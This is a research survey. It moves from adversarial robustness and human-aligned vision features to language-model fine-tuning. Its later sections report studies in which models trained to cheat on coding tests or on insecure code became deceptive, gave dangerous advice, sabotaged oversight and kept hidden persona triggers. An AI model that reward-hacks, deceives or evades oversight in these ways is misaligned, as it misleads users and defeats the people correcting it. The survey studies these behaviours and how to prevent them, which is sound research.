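Adversarially trained networks are often not robust to changes other than those used in training. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network trained on digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel has very little robustness to changes of 0.4. Training can still make a network too insensitive to larger changes. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 was worse than an ordinary one at noticing digits altered by 0.3 or more. They also cite studies in which robustness to one type of small change reduced robustness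 to another.

Leaderboards usually rank networks on one type of change at a time. *Auto-ART (2026)*, which describes a tool for testing robustness, recommends testing on several types, because a network can score well on one and fail on others. People's features support recognition under many types of change, including blur, rotation and partial covering. If robust networks had learned the same features, becoming more robust to one type of change should also make them more robust to the others.

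### The cost and the ceiling

CIFAR-10 is the standard benchmark for robustness, usually tested using AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Salvatore and colleagues list networks that scored 60.0% in 2020 and 71.1% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 73.7%.

The top score has probably changed little since. For their March 2026 study, Salvatore and colleagues took no network newer than the 2024 one from the leaderboard, and *Auto-ART* still describes 70.7% as the state of the art. Neither is a complete survey, so a higher score may exist.

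On ImageNet, tests usually allow only half as large a change, 4/255 per pixel. Reznik and colleagues used four networks to make their images. The most robust, a large transformer called Swin-L, got 62.3% right under AutoAttack and 79.7% on clean images. Those figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so the first has a margin of error of about three points.

Robustness still reduces accuracy on clean images. The 2024 network classified 93.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary networks classify close to 100% correctly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation (2026)* reports a modest loss of clean accuracy for a newer defence and describes it as a common trade-off.

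To find out whether larger networks and more data would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the results to a formula, which for artificial images as good as real ones becomes

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. According to the fit, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make both the network and the dataset about three times as large.

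This helped them use computation more efficiently. Their network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% robust accuracy, while an earlier one with 267 million weights reached 70.7% using the same amount of training computation. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised chips available in 2024. This is a long extrapolation, since all their experiments together used a little over 10²² calculations.

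They then tested whether people could correctly classify the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By that standard, 727 were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

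Assuming people would have classified all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The attacks targeted the network, not people, so this figure doesn't measure human robustness. Three raters from the research team are also too few for a precise estimate, and they misclassified some of the clean versions of the images.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated human average to 96.5%. The network's score had to rise, because the network had misclassified every removed image. But a 17-point gap remains, so invalid images don't explain most of the difference.

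The invalid images also show that attacks on a robust network sometimes make a picture look like another object, which attacks on an ordinary network rarely do. This agrees with the results of Gaziv and colleagues, and suggests that robust networks sometimes fail because the attacker has changed features that people also use. Some changes within the standard budget therefore alter the right answer, so the trade-off found on digits also affects CIFAR-10. To get a perfect score, a network would have to disagree with people on those images.

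### Telling human-like features from smoother ones

The evidence so far supports a partial overlap between the features robust networks learn and those people use. Smoothness alone can't easily explain why image changes designed using a robust network lead people to report a chosen category. But if the networks' features were fully human-like, people should recognise the networks' metamers, and the networks should agree with people on unusual images about as often as people agree with each other.

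To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two groups of networks with the same architecture on the same images. One group would use adversarial training. The other would use ordinary training with a penalty on how steeply the output changes as the pixels change, which would make the networks smoother without training them on attacked images. The researchers would tune the penalty until both groups were equally accurate under attack, and include ordinary networks as a baseline. Feather and colleagues didn't make this comparison, because their smoothness penalty applied to the metamers and not to the network's training.

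People would then try to recognise metamers from all three groups and classify images on which the groups disagree. They would also label pairs of images altered by the same amount, where only one alteration turns the object into something else. This last test would show whether a network distinguishes alterations that change the object's identity from those that don't, or has become less sensitive to both.

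If adversarial training only makes networks smoother, the two robust groups should do equally well, and both should miss more of the meaningful changes than ordinary networks do. If it teaches more human-like features, the adversarially trained networks should do better than the smooth ones on all three tests, including on changes much larger than those used in training.

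## Can human judgments be trained into a model's features?

Adversarial training uses only one fact about human vision. Researchers can also ask people to judge images and put their answers into the training objective. The main obstacle is that people have judged too few images. The millions of odd-one-out answers for the THINGS dataset cover only 1,854 images, and a large network can overfit to so few.

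### How AligNet works

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025) introduces AligNet, which makes up for the shortage of human judgments by training a model to imitate them and then using it to label far more pictures than people could.

The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The researchers keep its weights fixed and fit a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, so that similarities between the transformed representations predict people's choices. Because people often disagree, a statistical model first estimates how likely they are to pick each of the three pairs as the most alike, and the researchers fit the transformation to those probabilities. A penalty keeps W close to a uniform scaling, so that images that were close together in the teacher's original representation stay close. The transformation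 raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, not far below the best possible score.

Next, the researchers use the teacher's new representations to sort the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs into clusters. They draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet.

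Finally, they train other models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. For each triplet the student minimises

loss = sum over the three pairs of p · log(p / q) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p is the teacher's probability that a pair is the most alike and q is the student's. The second term penalises the student's weights θ for moving away from their original values θ₀, so that the student keeps most of what it knew. To get q, the researchers divide the student's similarities by 100, take the exponential of each, and scale the results to add up to 1.

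One of the student models, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, originally placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. Suppose it receives images of a lizard, a dog and a fern.

| Pair | Teacher's similarity | p | Student's similarity ÷ 100 | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Lizard and fern | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.665 |
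| Dog and fern | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The first pair contributes 0.665 to the loss, the second −0.245 and the third nothing, so the total is 0.42. The gradient of the loss with respect to each scaled similarity is q − p, which is −0.42 for lizard and dog and +0.42 for lizard and fern. Training therefore moves the lizard's representation closer to the dog's and further from the fern's. If both similarities reach 1.5, the loss drops to 0.10. The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student also learns which triplets are hard to judge.

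### Gains at three levels of abstraction

The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgments they collected from 473 people. Some triplets show three pictures from different categories, some show three from the same category, and some show two from one category and one from another. The table gives each model's agreement with the majority choice before and after AligNet training.

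| Model and original training | Three different kinds | One category | Two from one category, one from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| CapPa, writing captions | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| SigLIP, matching captions | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv1, images alone | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
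| DINOv2, images alone | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| One person against the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The models improved most on triplets of different kinds, where the ImageNet classifier had been barely better than guessing. Several scores are higher than the human score. A model that has learned the average opinion will agree with the majority more often than an individual will, so these scores don't mean that the models judge similarity better than people do.

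Improvement within a category is more surprising, since THINGS has only one picture of each object and so contains no comparisons within a category. On a separate set of similarity ratings, AligNet brought the models closer to people for animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect that THINGS is more informative about animals and vehicles.

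The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. Before training, a model's uncertainty about different kinds of triplets had almost no correlation with how long people took to answer them. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5.

### How much of the gain comes from people?

AligNet changes several things at once, because a student that copies SigLIP also picks up whatever SigLIP learned from captions. The researchers used two controls to separate these effects. In one, students copied a teacher that had never been fitted to human choices. In the other, the researchers froze the student's weights and fitted only a linear transformation to the human choices. The table shows agreement with people on THINGS.

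| Model | Original | Copying the unfitted teacher | Linear transformation only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| CapPa | 40.6% | 47.0% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

For the last three models, the linear transformation accounts for nearly all of the gain. These models already had the features needed to predict people's choices but weighted them wrongly. For the ImageNet classifier, the transformation accounts for less than half of the gain, so the classifier probably lacked some of the features or encoded them in a form that a linear transformation can't use. About half of its improvement came from copying SigLIP and half from the human choices.

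Human data contributed less to performance on other tasks. In one test, the researchers froze each model and fitted a linear classifier with a single labelled example per class. AligNet improved the result in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of cats and dogs rose 2.7-fold. But student models whose teacher had not been fitted to human choices gained nearly as much. Human choices added a small, statistically significant further gain, so most of the improvement is not evidence that human-like features generalise better.

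The evidence from distribution shift is a little more favourable. The BREEDS tests train a classifier on some subtypes of a category and test it on others, such as training on Dalmatians and testing on poodles. Every model improved, including the large SigLIP model that had served as teacher. Because SigLIP was trained on its own labels, its improvement must have come from the human choices, the clustering or the extra training. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that the human choices matter more here.

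Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because models misclassify them. The average gain was only 1.8 points on images with noise, blur and similar damage, and 1.4 points on drawings and other renditions. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on both of these.

In these results, models that resembled people more did not always perform better. The largest ImageNet classifier agreed with people on 34.8% of THINGS triplets, barely above chance, yet it was the best of the original models at spotting the picture from a different category. That task evidently didn't require a close match to people. In earlier work, Muttenthaler and others found that a transformation fitted more freely to human choices matched people slightly better than one that preserved each image's neighbours, but performed worse on other tasks. When the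 AligNet researchers trained students directly on THINGS, without the teacher, the students' accuracy with one example per class fell below the original model's in almost every case.

### A before-and-after comparison by another team

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares nine AligNet models with their original versions. It summarises each model by 50 dimensions, each of which groups images by a shared property, and uses only those dimensions in its tests.

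| Measure | Original models | AligNet models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on triplets | 48.0% | 57.9% |
| Correlation with activity in monkeys' visual cortex | 0.352 | 0.404 |
| Average universality score | 0.203 | 0.258 |

The recordings come from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. The universality score measures how closely a model's dimensions match their counterparts in a reference set of 162 vision models, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It is an average degree of agreement, not the share of features that models have in common. The score rose in eight of the nine models, though the 95% confidence interval for the average rise runs from 0.011 to 0.100.

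The triplet result is the least independent of the three, because its questions come from THINGS and AligNet's teacher learned from people's answers to THINGS questions. The brain result is better evidence, because AligNet training used no brain recordings. The two teams share no authors, but Mahner belongs to the Berlin research group where AligNet's lead author worked. The comparison also doesn't include students trained by a teacher that was not fitted to human judgments, so some of the gain may come from copying SigLIP.

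### Training on the regions people use

Similarity judgments don't reveal which part of an image a person relied on. Maps like those in ClickMe do, and in 2022 Thomas Fel and others worked on bringing networks' recognition strategies closer to people's. One way to train on such maps is to add a penalty for the difference between the human map and the network's own attribution map:

loss = classification error + λ · (distance between the two maps)

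Training a network to match people's maps of which pixels matter should discourage proxies that lie outside the object, such as a background or a chest drain, but it does much less to discourage fragile features inside the object. Suppose a dog's face covers two pixels, with brightness a and b. One network computes a + b, the overall brightness, and another computes a − b, a fine texture. Both depend equally on both pixels, so their maps of how strongly each pixel matters are identical, and even a perfect match to people's maps would not tell the two networks apart. But an attacker who raises a by 0.1 and lowers b by 0.1 leaves the first output unchanged and moves the second by 0.2.

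### Similarity depends on the context

AligNet gives each image one fixed representation, so the similarity between two images never changes, even though human judgments of similarity do. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that these judgments depend on context and can even be asymmetric. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a geometric model can still fit them well if the context sets the weight of each dimension.

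Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built this idea into a network. The similarity of images i and j, given a context image c, is

s = xᵢᵀ · A_c · xⱼ

where a small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. In one of their examples, the three pictures are a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse, and the context is a deer. Suppose the representation has one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). With fixed similarities, the cart scores 0.6 with the dog and 0.8 with the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the scores become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out. People chose the canoe too. No fixed set of similarities can give both answers.

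The context improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version with only a fixed transformation. It helped both ordinary and AligNet models, so AligNet had not already captured the effect of context.

The size of the gain is hard to interpret because of how the researchers obtained the triplets. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues made each triplet from the two chosen pictures and one that people had passed over, and used the central picture as the context. People had therefore compared every picture with the central one, which the version without context never received. A harder baseline to beat would be a fixed space that rejects whichever of the three pictures is farthest from the central one.

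The wording of the question matters too. The AligNet researchers asked 49 people to rate pairs of images on which two versions of a student model disagreed most. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the version trained on human choices and at −0.12 with those from the version trained without them. The instructions told people to ignore superficial visual features and judge the content, whereas a designer matching fabrics would want judgments based on those visual features. The participants in Levels were also aged 18 to 50, fluent in English and recruited online, and the researchers acknowledge that similarity may vary across individuals and cultures.

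### Are aligned models harder to attack?

The gains on ImageNet-A don't show that AligNet makes a model resistant to adversarial attacks, because the photographs in that dataset were not altered to fool a particular model. The AligNet paper reports no test on images with small adversarial changes.

There is good reason to doubt that the method would help much, because its loss compares only unaltered photographs, and a small fragile feature can survive that comparison. Suppose a representation has ten ordinary features of size 1 and a fragile one of size 0.1. If two images share all of them, the ordinary features add 10 to their similarity and the fragile one adds 0.01. Removing the fragile feature would hardly change any odd-one-out choice, so training does little to remove it. A classifier that uses the representation can still give that feature a weight of 10 and rely on it as much as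 on any other. A model can therefore match the measured judgments while keeping its old features, and the penalty for changing the weights makes this more likely.

The changes inside the AligNet models were also larger in later layers. Scores barely changed on a test of how closely the models' first five layers, out of 12, match human perception of distorted image patches, and one model did slightly worse. An attack on the pixels has to pass through those early layers first.

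AligNet clearly moved the representations of images from the same category closer together and those from different broad categories further apart. This might make it harder for an attack to get a lizard classified as a lorry, and easier to get one breed of dog classified as another. But pulling all animals together resembles training with coarse labels, which made networks easier to attack in the work on feature averaging. Alignment also concentrated more of the variation in a few directions, as heavy weight decay did in the networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied. Without testing attacks on the aligned networks, we can only guess whether alignment makes them easier or harder to attack.

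To settle it, researchers could train four versions of the same pretrained model:

- The first learns from the normal AligNet teacher.
- The second learns from a teacher that was never fitted to human choices.
- The third learns from a teacher fitted to human answers that the researchers have shuffled among the triplets.
- The fourth learns from the normal teacher, but an attacker first alters each student's images to raise the loss as much as a fixed budget allows.

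They would fit the same kind of classifier to each version and attack the whole system, separating attacks that cross a broad category boundary from those that stay within a broad category. If the first version withstands attacks better than the second and third, the human judgments themselves reduce vulnerability. If it does so only for attacks that cross broad boundaries, the judgments have mostly rearranged the categories. The fourth version would show whether human similarity data help once the objective also covers altered images.

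Researchers could separately test whether the old features remain. They would freeze the original and aligned models and fit a linear classifier on each, using the fixed-class set of altered, relabelled images from Ilyas and colleagues, in which only fragile features point to the true label. If the classifier learns the true labels as well with the aligned model as with the original, the aligned model has kept its fragile features, even if its similarities closely match people's.

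## How far do data and objectives shape features in language models?

Human judgments are scarce in vision research, but chatbot developers routinely collect them for training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Many also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both the data and the objective can strengthen traits such as flattery, deceit and malice, which are the features of concern here.

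### Proxies in the reward

The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of answers to the same question, where a person has marked the better answer in each pair. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the standard formula for the person's choice is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp( r(B) − r(A) ))

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for why the person preferred an answer, so anything that correlates with people's choices can raise the score.

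Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the longer one typically has 100 extra words. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the longer answer about 0.4 higher, since log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4. If its score rises linearly with length, 500 words of padding add 2 points, as much as an improvement that people would prefer 88% of the time. Length is then a proxy, like the chest drain. A confident tone can become a proxy in the same way, and so can agreement with the user's opinions, which leads to the flattery that researchers call sycophancy.

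Reinforcement learning makes such a proxy more harmful because it strengthens whatever raises the score. Similarly, an attacker keeps any pixel change that raises a classifier's loss.

Developers often reward code for passing automatic tests, but a model can pass by returning the expected outputs without solving the problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied models trained to cheat on real coding tasks. The models scored 0% on the team's main test of malicious behaviour, but they became more deceptive, made up more facts and sabotaged human oversight more often.

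### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can have much broader effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The fine-tuned model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here refers to harmful or malicious behaviour, not to a mismatch between a model's representations and people's.

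The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Researchers sample 100 answers to each, and another model grades them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from the malicious intent that an unrequested flaw implies. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model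 for programming.

The second control now looks less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the insecure code requested for teaching. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the questions as class material. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. The effect of the class framing depends on the model, since GPT-4o trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

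Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects caused the same misalignment as training on insecure code. Correct advice on the same questions didn't cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests was affected about as much as the ordinary one.

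Wang and colleagues also changed the objective by training o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers, instead of giving it bad answers to imitate. This too produced broad misalignment, although a grader's score carries far less information than a written answer. They suggest that the model already represented the broad trait, so training only had to strengthen it. Hermann and Lampinen saw something similar in vision models, where training mostly strengthened the feature that was easier to decode before training.

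### The features behind it

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of the model's middle layer. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.

A rise in activation doesn't show that a feature causes the behaviour, so the researchers added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether the model's answers became misaligned. They limited how much of each direction they added so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced those models' misalignment.

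The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking the model to play a character. Across the models Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

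These features suggest how narrow training could have broad effects. If a model has learned to imitate many kinds of characters, training it on bad advice can strengthen its representation of a villain. This lowers the training error by making bad advice more probable, but it also makes the villain's other behaviors more likely. After o3-mini was trained on bad answers, the reasoning it wrote before answering sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which fits this explanation.

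No single feature accounts for all the bad behaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a sarcasm feature did reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues also selected the features using a test that already elicited the bad behaviour, and auditors looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have such a test. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But Wang and colleagues didn't show that this ranking could identify which features cause a problem nobody has anticipated.

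A team that included researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took a more direct route. Their persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, start from a description of a trait in ordinary language. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is a difference between two averages:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

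The researchers use the layer where adding v affects the trait most strongly. Adding v while the model generates an answer strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the vectors for sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) on three open models. The original models scored between 4% and 34% on these traits, and strongly subtracting the vectors brought every score below 6%. Answers stayed coherent except when the hallucination vector was subtracted from Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced its coherence score to 40%. A direction that controls a trait can therefore also affect the model's other abilities.

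### How easily further training reverses the effect

Emergent misalignment is easy to undo, at least on the standard tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four examples of secure code in each. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so broad misalignment can fade while more of the habit of writing insecure code remains.

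Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on a much larger set of 10,000 good chatbot answers. The model still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often when told to format its answers as a Python string. Even then, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, so the extra training had removed most of the misaligned answers.

Mixing good and bad examples in the same training run worked less well. The table shows the misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code mixed with good chatbot answers.

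| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained mostly on bad data can therefore look almost harmless until a prompt resembles that data. The model probably learns this pattern easily because all the bad examples are code and all the good ones are chat. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code instead, a mixture with 75% insecure code caused mild misalignment on ordinary questions.

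Making the good and bad examples look alike doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if the dish contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. As with proxies in images, the model had learned to rely on a cue that predicted the right behaviour in training, and the standard test didn't include that cue.

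### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Sometimes the only available data teach a useful skill and a bad trait together. Inoculation prompting deals with this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the bad trait, then removing the instruction afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

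Inoculation uses the instruction to weaken the training signal. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish without the instruction and a 90% chance with it. In the standard loss, the signal that pushes the model towards Spanish is proportional to one minus this probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10 with the instruction. The same weakening causes gradient starvation in image classifiers, where an easy feature leaves little signal for learning a harder one.

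Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a smaller model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt, although it hadn't before. A similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that described subtly faulty code reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention faults made little difference.

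Adding the general prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during finetuning on insecure code reduced emergent misalignment to very low levels. The models still wrote insecure code, because the prompt accounts for the broad trait of malice but not the narrow skill of writing insecure code.

The main side effect is that a cue can often still bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When given that format and asked for its name, the model fine-tuned without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to almost 100%, much higher than without inoculation.

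Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in many answers. The models evidently respond to the wording of the prompt more than to its meaning. The results also varied greatly between runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some runs never produced the persona and others produced it 90% of the time.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that these triggers bring the trait back more strongly when the activations they produce are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicts the strength of this effect better than similarity in text does. Inoculating at an earlier stage of training doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks bad examples with an invented word, and every test prompt containing that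 word increased misalignment.

The way training data are produced affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they restored the prompt, 21.6% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned if the false answers used in training came from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Part of that drop may come from the change in format, since the rate fell to 6.3% when the researchers kept the markers around the reasoning but deleted its text.

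### Adding a direction, or removing one

Inoculation prompting works only if the model can produce the trait on request. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed with persona vectors, avoids this by changing the activations directly. During fine-tuning, researchers replace each activation z in one layer with

z′ = z + c · v

where v is the trait's persona vector and c sets the strength. They remove the addition before using the model. Suppose the training data call for a reading of 1 along v and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training would change the weights until they supplied the whole 1. If the researchers add 0.6, the weights need to supply only 0.4, and 0.4 is all that remains when the addition is gone.

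Tang and colleagues measured how well this works on data chosen to teach sycophancy or hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores after training with the strongest steering, along with the models' success rate on HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests.

| Model and trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests met, without steering | With steering |
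|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of the trait usually survived. These results suggest that one direction doesn't capture the whole trait, contrary to what the simple example above assumes. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only knowledge would have missed the large changes in how often the models refused harmful requests.

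In the hallucination experiments, those changes made the models safer. The training data had made them comply with harmful requests much more often, and steering may have counteracted this. But sycophancy steering made Llama comply slightly more often on HarmBench and less often on another safety test. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, does the reverse. It removes the unwanted concept's direction from the activations while the model trains:

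z′ = z − ⟨z, v⟩ · v

where v has length 1. For example, if z is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), z′ is (3, 0). The later layers receive no information along v, and the gradient along v is zero as well, so training gains nothing by strengthening the concept there. In practice, researchers often remove several directions. The model might still learn the trait through any they have missed.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in nine experiments, each with one trait to keep, such as answering in French, and one to suppress. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave better trade-offs between the two goals than concept ablation. This ranking is tentative because the results varied widely between experiments.

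Their own method trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the bad trait. They freeze this adapter and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first one. Because the bad trait is already present, training pushes the second adapter less toward learning it. A frozen adapter with random weights gave about the same result as ordinary training, so the extra weights alone don't explain the benefit.

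This worked even for traits the model couldn't or wouldn't produce on request, including a new cipher and hate speech. In three experiments where inoculation prompting left hidden triggers, the basic version of the method left no new triggers that the researchers could find, but it retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. Versions that retained more left some triggers. The method's average advantage over the other methods is uncertain.

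### Changing what a model reads first

All of these methods start from a pretrained model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how it later behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI.

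Researchers filtered most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, out of one model's training data. For two other models, they added about 1% artificial text, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved badly or well in difficult situations. They then gave each model two groups of questions, with thousands of scenarios in total, each offering one good and one bad option. The artificial text covered the situations in the first group but not the second.

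| Pretraining text | Bad option chosen, first group | Bad option chosen, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to situations that the added text didn't cover. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency to misbehave. The low scores are more informative, but choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

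The difference persisted after all the models received the same fine-tuning, first on conversations and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with safety examples in both. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time on the first group of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% bad choices against 13.2%, without that instruction).

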